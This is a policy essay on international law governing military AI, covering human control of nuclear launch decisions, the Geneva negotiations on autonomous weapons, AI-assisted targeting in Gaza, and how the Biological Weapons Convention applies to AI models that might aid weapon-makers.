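Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published this position at the time, and Chinese state television repeated it in CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a report on US–China relations and AI. But the leaders did not define human control or address AI systems that influence the decision.

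In December 2024, the US Congress included a policy in its annual defence law that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks that confirm an order is genuine and the principle that people must act to carry out the president's decision. The policy goes beyond a diplomatic statement because it is in law, but it carries no penalty and leaves the armed forces free to use AI for warning and planning. A stricter 2023 bill would have prohibited federal spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. It did not pass as a separate law.

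In December 2025, the UN General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The demand applies until states have eliminated all nuclear weapons. Because it covers whole systems, it also applies to the stages before a launch decision.

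The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against it. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

The six states that voted against the nuclear resolution are unlikely to want machines to launch their weapons, since three of them had promised human control in 2022. Britain and France did not oppose a more general resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted on the same day by 167 votes to 5. So their objection was probably to the nuclear text, perhaps because it would let other states judge how they run some of their most secret systems. Russia, Israel, North Korea and the United States voted against both resolutions,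 so their objections seem to be broader. President Donald Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding on military AI in a television interview. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The second statement is narrower than the first because it would allow a machine to carry out a minor attack alone, and Bessent did not explain what counts as major.

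The Chinese account is more general. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Yang and Wang (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report does not mention military decisions, and it attributes this call to Xi alone. Yang and Wang did report agreements when they wanted to, including one between the two sides to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

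According to VOA, neither government included the military understanding in a written statement after the talks. HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought some minimal guardrails were good but had not discussed definitions. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Bessent's version covers more decisions than the Lima statement of 2024, but there is less evidence that China agreed to it.

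On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a separate declaration on nuclear weapons. According to the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but did not mention AI.

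Ozimek (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* that all three governments published similar versions of the declaration. He traced its sentence about nuclear war to a 1984 speech by President Ronald Reagan and a 1985 US–Soviet statement. Repeating that sentence had some value because New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, had expired in February 2026. But the leaders set no date for the new dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

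China has resisted three-way nuclear limits with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 for each of the other two. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control might be easier to negotiate, since it would not require any of the three to give up a warhead.

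### What international law adds

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued an advisory opinion on nuclear weapons in July 1996 at the General Assembly's request. Advisory opinions do not bind states but carry great authority among lawyers. The judges found no rule that specifically permits nuclear weapons and no universal ban on them. They held that any use must comply with the UN Charter and humanitarian law, and that using nuclear weapons would generally violate humanitarian law. But they could not decide whether a state might lawfully use them in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" when its survival was at stake. The Court split seven to seven on that part of the opinion, and its president cast the deciding vote.

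The exception the judges left open would not easily cover a launch in response to a false alarm, because no attack would threaten the state's survival. AI does not change the law here, but it could make a mistaken launch more or less likely.

A lawyer could build an argument for human control on the judges' opinion, although they wrote nothing about computers making the decision. If humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, someone must judge whether an attack would hit a lawful target and whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. If a machine launched by itself, nobody would make those judgements about the actual attack. Leaders cannot know in advance whether a future alarm will be real or what a strike would achieve, which weakens the possible reply that they could make the judgements beforehand by setting the conditions for a launch.

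This argument is strong against fully automatic launch but much weaker against AI in early warning or planning, where a president still makes the final choice. The duty to verify targets would count against relying on a tool that nobody had tested properly. But Britain and France maintain that the new rules in Additional Protocol I do not apply to nuclear weapons, and the United States has not joined the Protocol. All three could therefore accept the older customary principles and still dispute the detailed duties.

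In their 1996 opinion, the judges also considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions that had declared nuclear weapons illegal. They concluded that the resolutions showed deep concern but, given the many votes against and abstentions, did not prove that states accepted a ban as law. The same reasoning makes it hard to treat the December 2025 resolution as proof of a customary duty, especially since most nuclear-armed states opposed it.

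The separate promises of nuclear-armed states are better evidence of a shared practice, but those states have presented human control as a policy, not a legal requirement. They also have their own reasons for it, since few leaders would want a machine to take over their most important power. Governments could supply the missing sense of legal obligation by stating in the future that international law requires human control.

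A spoken promise can sometimes bind a state. In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, held that the Norwegian foreign minister's oral assurance about Greenland bound Norway. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements obliged it to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Both cases involved clear promises by officials who could speak for their country. Bessent was describing a conversation between two other people, his wording changed during the interview, and China has not confirmed his version. The Lima statement is clearer and better documented, but Biden and Xi affirmed a principle without showing that they intended to take on a legal duty.

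In 1996, the International Court of Justice identified one firm obligation for nuclear-armed states, holding unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring those negotiations to a conclusion. The judges drew on Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China, Russia and the United States have all joined. A dialogue on nuclear risks could lead to such negotiations but cannot replace them. The duty is difficult to enforce. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear weapons, sued Britain, India and Pakistan over it, but in 2016 the Court dismissed the cases without deciding whether the three states had broken the law.

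A binding promise of human control would still be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz contrast AI with the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No similar measurement would show whether software had influenced a warning or ranked a list of targets. An inspector who watched an officer turn a launch key would not learn why the officer believed the alarm. A government could also change the software after the inspection, and few governments would let a rival examine the system, because the rival might find weaknesses that would help it disable the system.

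Governments could still make their promises more credible without opening their systems to inspection. They could publish a rule that no alarm reaches the president until two independently run types of sensor agree, and list the tasks they will not give to AI. The United States and China could also explain false alarms to each other through the AI incident channel they agreed to set up in September 2026. A rival could not confirm that a government was following its published rules, but that government's own officers and legislators could hold it to them.

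## The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

Governments find it harder to agree on human control of conventional weapons than of nuclear ones, because armed forces see advantages in letting machines choose targets. They have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose parties can add a protocol for each new kind of weapon. On 21 November 2026, the Convention's 128 parties agreed to spend two more years developing an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be a treaty.

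### How the subject reached Geneva

The campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch called for a ban on autonomous weapons in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the lawyer Bonnie Docherty. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked states to stop developing such weapons until they had agreed on rules. The Convention's members took up the subject later that year and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes. At the end of 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

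The group moved slowly because any member could block its conclusions. In 2019 the members agreed on eleven guiding principles, which confirmed that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they asked the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" (UN, 2025), without deciding what kind it would be. An instrument can be a treaty or a mere declaration, so states that disagreed about a treaty could still work on the same text.

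Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). The three votes against in 2024 came from Belarus, North Korea and Russia, according to the UN. The United States did not vote against the resolution, but Human Rights Watch said American opposition was the main reason the text included no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

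In December 2025 the Assembly adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. It asked the Convention's members to finish the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement reported by Anews. Support for a treaty is probably lower than these votes suggest, because a state could vote for an instrument and still want a non-binding one.

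### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews. The British government had said its weapons would always be under human control, and in 2013 the group asked what that control would involve.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the idea of meaningful human control in a 2016 paper for the Geneva talks. They started from the view that a machine should not use force without any human control, and added that a person who presses a button whenever a computer prompts them, knowing nothing about the target, does not have enough control either. They set four conditions for meaningful control: the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent; users must have accurate information about the target and its surroundings; people must have time to make a judgement and intervene; and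 someone must be accountable for the result.

A person can meet these conditions without approving each strike. For example, an officer might send a drone to destroy enemy radars within a ten-kilometre square over the next hour. If she knows which radar signal the drone looks for, has checked that no airport in the area uses a similar one, and can recall the drone, she has a good idea of what it will do. She would know much less about what the drone would encounter if it patrolled for a month.

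The United States has long preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. In September 2025 the expert group was still debating a compromise, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). A year later the group settled on "control and human judgment". Russia accepts human control but wants each state to choose its form, which would let a government satisfy the phrase with very little supervision.

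### The September 2026 text

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to diplomats the following week. In the UN's automatic transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he says the report has five main parts: a description of the weapons, a statement that humanitarian law applies to them, a requirement for control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility.

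An earlier draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description would apply equally to a drone, a ship or a fixed gun. Anews explains that whoever activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. But many weapons are hard to classify. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres. If a pilot has already chosen the target, such a drone arguably falls outside the draft's description.

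Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened the final report, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The group removed references to ethics and to the weapons' design and development. It also narrowed the scope from all international law to humanitarian law and dropped the words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability".

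These words overlap heavily with Roff and Moyes's first condition, so the report requires control but leaves out much of what they thought made control possible. Some of the idea survives, because In den Bosch said people must still be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects. The United States called the paragraphs on human judgment "critical advances", while Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

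### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating the rest

Most supporters of new rules favour a two-tier model, under which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. French and Spanish diplomats said in September that the report followed this model, but Cuba's delegate expressed regret that, in his or her view, it did not.

They could disagree because much depends on what the prohibition covers. Human Rights Watch says the report restricts systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law. But using a weapon in breach of that law is already illegal. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit systems that target people, even if they could be used lawfully. It would also allow the remaining systems to target only objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks. A school is a military objective only while soldiers are using it, so a system that attacked schools would have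 to detect when the soldiers left.

Some hypothetical weapons show the difference between these approaches.

| Invented weapon | Ban only systems that cannot comply with existing law | Red Cross proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles | Allowed | Allowed, with limits |
| Drone that hunts tanks for an hour | Allowed if its users can limit its effects | Allowed, with limits |
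| Gun that fires at anyone who enters a fenced zone | Allowed if its users can reliably keep civilians out | Banned |
| Drone that changes its own targets unpredictably | Banned if its users cannot direct it at military targets | Banned |

The Red Cross approach would prohibit some otherwise lawful uses in exchange for a clearer rule. An inspector could more easily establish that a gun targets people than that its owner would always keep civilians away. But an army that relies on such guns to defend a border would have to give them up even if it had never harmed a civilian.

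### What the Review Conference decided

The Convention's parties hold a review conference every five years, and campaigners saw the one in November 2026 as their best chance of a treaty. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition in asking for a mandate to negotiate a new protocol within a year. By September, 76 states had supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 parties.

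Before the conference, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Six of them had explained their reasons at the September meeting. Austria warned that different national interpretations could undermine international law, and New Zealand wanted common standards that would last. Brazil, Ireland and Mexico argued that years of discussion had produced enough agreement to start negotiating. Panama suggested that the experts meet for no more than five days if they were only going to repeat themselves.

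The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported a treaty and told the same meeting that the group's mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done". Its president had given broader reasons in a 2025 speech, *Preserving human control over the use of force*. She feared that states would soon put these weapons into widespread use and lose their chance to regulate them, and she objected on ethical grounds to machines choosing who lives and who dies.

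Russia answered that humanitarian law already applied in full and that it saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Its delegate claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States wanted the experts to hold more meetings over several years, with subgroups on technical questions. Israel gave little detail. It said that the Convention was the right forum and that the September report did not settle what form any rules would take. In earlier sessions, Israel had argued that existing law was adequate and that autonomous weapons might help soldiers comply with it.

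About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Africanews. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "some countries have the power, some countries have the majority". Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons within two years* reported that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure.

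The conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Its president, Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The experts will write the instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a treaty was "still open".

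The new mandate is stronger than the old one because the experts must now develop the instrument. But the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028. Supporters could ask for a special conference under Article 8 of the Convention, an option Panama suggested exploring. A majority of members can call one, but the conference would have to adopt a protocol in the same way as states adopted the Convention, by consensus.

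Supporters could also write a separate treaty outside the Convention, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the landmine treaty, but most countries joined and the trade in mines almost stopped. In 2025 and 2026, Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the treaty because they feared an attack by Russia. In September, Singapore's delegate warned that a treaty on autonomous weapons would hardly be effective without the states that develop them.

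### Whether existing law is enough

Legal scholars were arguing over a new treaty before the Geneva talks began. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman opposed a ban. They expected autonomy to arrive gradually, as engineers added features to existing weapons, so there would be no obvious point at which to prohibit it. They also thought machines might eventually protect civilians better than frightened or angry soldiers. Anderson and Waxman wanted states to apply existing law through careful national reviews and to develop shared standards over time.

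Michael Schmitt's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) distinguishes a weapon that is unlawful in itself from the unlawful use of a lawful weapon. A machine that cannot tell soldiers from civilians could still be lawful in a remote desert or far out at sea, where there are no civilians. A commander who sent it into a city would break the law. Russia's position in Geneva is close to Schmitt's, although Schmitt accepted that some autonomous weapons would be unlawful.

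Docherty doubts that machines can make the judgements the law requires. *Losing Humanity* gives the example of a mother who runs towards a soldier because her children are playing with toy guns nearby. A person might recognise her fear, but a machine might detect only an approaching adult and two weapons. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Docherty argued that prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander who had neither intended nor foreseen a machine's attack, and that victims would struggle to sue the manufacturer.

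She also relies on the Martens Clause, an old provision that protects people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" when no treaty covers their case. Schmitt replies that the clause only fills gaps, and that treaties and customary law already regulate weapons. His reading makes it hard to derive a ban from the clause alone. But governments can still cite humanity and public conscience as reasons to write a new treaty.

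Schmitt is right that the same weapon can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. His argument helps less in cities, where much modern fighting takes place and each army decides for itself whether its weapon is good enough. The United States also told the September meeting that the experts needed more time to clarify how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. That admission supports detailed new guidance but does not show that it must be binding.

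### Paying for harm without proving fault

Rebecca Crootof accepts that a ban is unlikely and focuses on legal responsibility when an attack goes wrong. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly, in which case no one would be guilty of a war crime. She proposed an approach based on tort law, under which courts can order compensation for civil wrongs. States would pay for serious violations of humanitarian law by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody was at fault.

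Suppose that an army tests a drone thoroughly and sends it to attack military trucks. The drone mistakes an ambulance for a truck and kills six people. If the commander took every feasible precaution, prosecutors would have no case and the state could deny breaking the law. Under Crootof's scheme, the state would still owe compensation because its machine attacked an ambulance. Many national laws similarly require a company that blasts with explosives to pay for the damage even if it was careful.

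Crootof later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks with any weapon. This would help more victims, but states would probably resist it harder because they would have to pay for harm that the law currently permits.

A rich state might treat paying compensation as a cost of war and carry on as before. Crootof answers that the expense would still give it a reason to buy safer weapons, and that prosecutors could charge anyone who acted intentionally. States could also hide weapon failures to avoid paying, so claimants would need access to records of what the weapon detected and why it fired.

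Victims would need somewhere to bring a claim. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany over Nazi war crimes, because a state is generally immune from lawsuits in another state's courts. A special commission can avoid this problem. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, a UN commission used Iraq's oil revenue to pay victims about $52 billion. But the Security Council created that commission after Iraq had lost a war, and a permanent member could veto a similar commission for claims against itself.

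### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

The Geneva text covers only weapons, so it leaves out decision-support systems, which armed forces already use to find targets. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. It also reports that the Pentagon used AI tools, including Anthropic's model Claude, in the war with Iran.

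The journalist Yuval Abraham described one Israeli system in *'Lavender'*, which +972 Magazine published in April 2024. Six unnamed intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Staff had checked several hundred of the names and found that about 90% were correct. Officers said they often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man.

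The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders cannot verify either account.

If Abraham's figures are right, the number of people wrongly marked was

37,000 × 10% = 3,700

The army did not attack everyone on the list, so the estimate is not a count of people killed. It is also rough. If staff had checked 300 names chosen at random, the usual margin of error would give a range of about 2,400 to 5,000. At 20 seconds per name, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

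The rule on proportionality does not cover this total because commanders apply it to one attack at a time. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes on people its software has marked as fighters. Each strike has a 90% chance of killing a fighter and a 10% chance of killing a civilian marked by mistake, and each also kills one bystander. A commander weighing one strike expects it to kill 0.9 fighters and 1.1 civilians. All the strikes together would kill about 900 fighters and 1,100 civilians, 100 of them because of the software's mistakes. Each commander might approve a strike because its target was important, but nobody has to judge whether the total is acceptable.

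Other rules are more useful. A 20-second check of a target will often fall short of the duty to verify it. Attackers must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, although lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this duty. Legal reviewers could set a maximum error rate before the army used the software, but states dispute whether the duty to review weapons covers software that only recommends targets.

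In Abraham's account, a person approved the strikes, so a rule that only required human involvement would have changed little. Roff and Moyes's conditions would have made more of a difference, because an officer with 20 seconds has little time or information to disagree.

### Military-AI summits and the Political Declaration

Governments discuss decision-support systems at separate summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Another 30, including China, did not, according to the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its declaration, and the United States and China declined.

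The United States launched its Political Declaration at the first summit, in The Hague. Governments that endorse it agree to test military AI thoroughly, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train staff to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures would apply to software such as Lavender, so the Declaration has a wider scope than the Geneva text. But each government judges its own compliance, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the Declaration.

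### Whether autonomous weapons could cause a catastrophe

Maas and colleagues doubted that manufacturers could soon produce enough drones for a swarm to kill a million people. Production has since grown quickly, and Ukraine's government said in late 2024 that its factories could make four million drones a year. Most of the drones need human pilots and have a short range. If one in ten killed someone, four million drones would kill 400,000 people, still below the one-million threshold.

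Autonomy could make attacks on this scale easier because each drone would no longer need a pilot. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that a small group could then launch as many weapons as it could buy. According to Mother Jones, Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that some autonomous weapons are already "easy to purchase or even to create".

The evidence so far points to serious but limited harm. A UN report cited by Mother Jones attributed more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026 to drone strikes, including some by semi-autonomous drones. That is more than 1,100 people, about a thousandth of Maas and colleagues' threshold.

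A treaty among states would not stop an armed group from combining a commercial drone with free software. Since 2004, the Security Council has required every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from such groups, but it has no similar rule for autonomous weapons. The Geneva experts could propose controls on sales and key components, but the removal of design and development from the September text suggests that some governments would resist them.

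Rapid escalation is the more plausible route to a global catastrophe. Two armies might deploy systems that respond to each other faster than their commanders can follow. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and US share prices plunged within minutes. A five-second pause in one market helped to end the fall, but nobody could impose one on two hostile armies. In a wargame that RAND published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. One game is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real crisis. Escalation would also cause a global catastrophe only if it led to a very large war, most likely a nuclear one.

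Two autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, attacking only soldiers and tanks, and still start a war between the states that own them. The law on the use of force offers some protection. In 1986 the International Court of Justice distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident", so a state might have no right to use force in self-defence after a single mistaken drone strike. But its leaders would first have to know that the strike was a mistake. Without waiting for the Geneva experts to finish in 2028, neighbouring states could agree to keep autonomous weapons away from a disputed border and to report malfunctions immediately over a hotline.

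## AI and the ban on biological weapons

States banned biological weapons more than fifty years ago, while the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are still divided over whether to ban them. But nobody checks whether governments obey the biological weapons ban. AI adds another problem, because the treaty binds states and a capable model might help a person acting alone make a biological weapon.

### What the Convention prohibits

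The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) calls it the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. It has 190 parties, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons in war but allowed states to make and keep them.

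Article I of the Convention defines the ban by purpose, not by a list of forbidden agents. Parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. A vaccine laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe that an army may not keep for an attack. Because there is no list, the ban covers new and artificial agents without an amendment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a biological weapon as a pathogen or toxin that someone deliberately releases, but a state breaks Article I before any release, as soon as it starts developing such a weapon.

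Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states from transferring biological weapons or helping others acquire them, and Article IV requires each state to prohibit and prevent such activity on its own territory.

The Convention has no inspectors, only a small support unit in Geneva. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose test, but it also has lists of chemicals and an organisation that inspects factories. A government that suspects a breach of the biological ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Russia complained in 2022 about American-backed laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an investigation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the United States accuses Russia and North Korea of violations. No party has withdrawn, but membership is weak evidence of compliance. The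 Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after it joined, as Russia's president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

### The failure of the 2001 protocol

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations by a new organisation. By 2001 the chair had produced a draft of about 200 pages. That July the United States rejected it, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose companies' trade secrets and American biodefence work. The negotiators needed consensus, so the talks collapsed.

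The two American objections were hard to satisfy together, because more intrusive visits would have detected more but also exposed more. The difficulty arises because, as Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which is intended. Some specialists now think true verification may be impossible. Supporters of the protocol had the more modest aim of making cheating riskier and more expensive, which they thought visits would do even if inspectors missed some of it.

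### Resolution 1540

The Convention contains little about terrorists. In April 2004 the Security Council tried to fill that gap with Resolution 1540, which binds every UN member, including states outside the Convention. Governments must not support non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must make it a crime for such groups to acquire these weapons or for anyone to assist them, and they must control exports of related materials, equipment and technology.

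Some governments, including India's, objected that the fifteen states on the Security Council should not legislate for the whole world. In *The Security Council as World Legislature* (2005), the lawyer Stefan Talmon argued that the Council may make general rules if they are necessary and proportionate responses to a threat to peace. Compliance has been the bigger difficulty. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, describes the resolution as a promise to create national laws, a promise some states have not kept. The resolution does not set rules for how laboratories operate or how companies release AI models.

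### Whether AI helps beginners

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and split them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology questions switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the making of a virus, none of which involved a dangerous pathogen.

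The main test was whether people could complete the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance easily explains. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even this gap was just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task before they failed.

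Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 5 beginners in 100 could do a task without AI, about 7 could do it with AI, but the true number might be anywhere from 4 to 13.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. The researchers expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the central tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also didn't test obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, steps that would stop many real attackers. On the other hand, some participants used the models poorly, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work for advice.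 Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests beginners needed to see the work done.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board. The funding is a minor concern because the researchers registered their main test in advance and assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them. The age of the models matters more, since all of them date from mid-2025 and later models are considerably more capable.

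### What developers report

Companies' own findings are more worrying. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. In the company's tests, people using the model had written much better plans for acquiring such a weapon than people with only the internet. Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to carry out the experiments, which may explain why the trial found a much smaller effect.

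In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. The uplift finding is consistent with the trial, because a well-funded team with trained scientists can spot a model's mistakes and already has the practical skills that the beginners lacked.

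Specialised design software raises a similar concern about experts. When diplomats met in August 2026 to discuss the Convention, their chair pointed to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had warned the previous October that AI could soon help people develop biological weapons, but called the evidence "limited and contested".

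Anthropic's findings are self-assessments. A company might play down a danger to protect its sales, or exaggerate one to make its product look powerful. Governments could check such claims with their own expert staff, as the Federation of American Scientists recommends. But UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), a summary of a Washington Post article, reports that the White House biosecurity team shrank from about 30 specialists under Biden to a handful, one of them part-time and another without access to classified information. OpenAI has briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats, so officials are learning about the danger partly from a company they may need to regulate.

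### Releasing a model as "assistance"

Article III prohibits a state from assisting another state or an international organisation "in any way" to acquire biological weapons. A state would plainly break this rule if its officials adapted a model for a foreign weapons programme. The case is harder when a company releases a general-purpose model, and no court has decided it.

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a stranger abroad uses it to prepare an attack. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers cannot recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. The release is normally the company's act, not its government's, so the state has not assisted anyone. The text of Article III also mentions help to states and organisations, not to individuals. But the Convention's review conferences, which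 the parties hold every five years, have read the article more broadly, to cover recipients within countries too.

The government's knowledge would probably also matter. Article III does not mention knowledge, but lawyers have debated what a helper must know or intend under the general rule against helping another state break international law. Helmut Aust's *Complicity and the Law of State Responsibility* (2011) argues that the helper must intend to support the wrong. On that view, publishing a model for general use would almost never count as unlawful help. Harriet Moynihan's *Aiding and Assisting* (2016) accepts knowledge without intent, and treats a government that deliberately avoids finding out as if it knew. But she requires knowledge of a specific wrong, so a vague awareness that somebody might misuse a model would not be enough.

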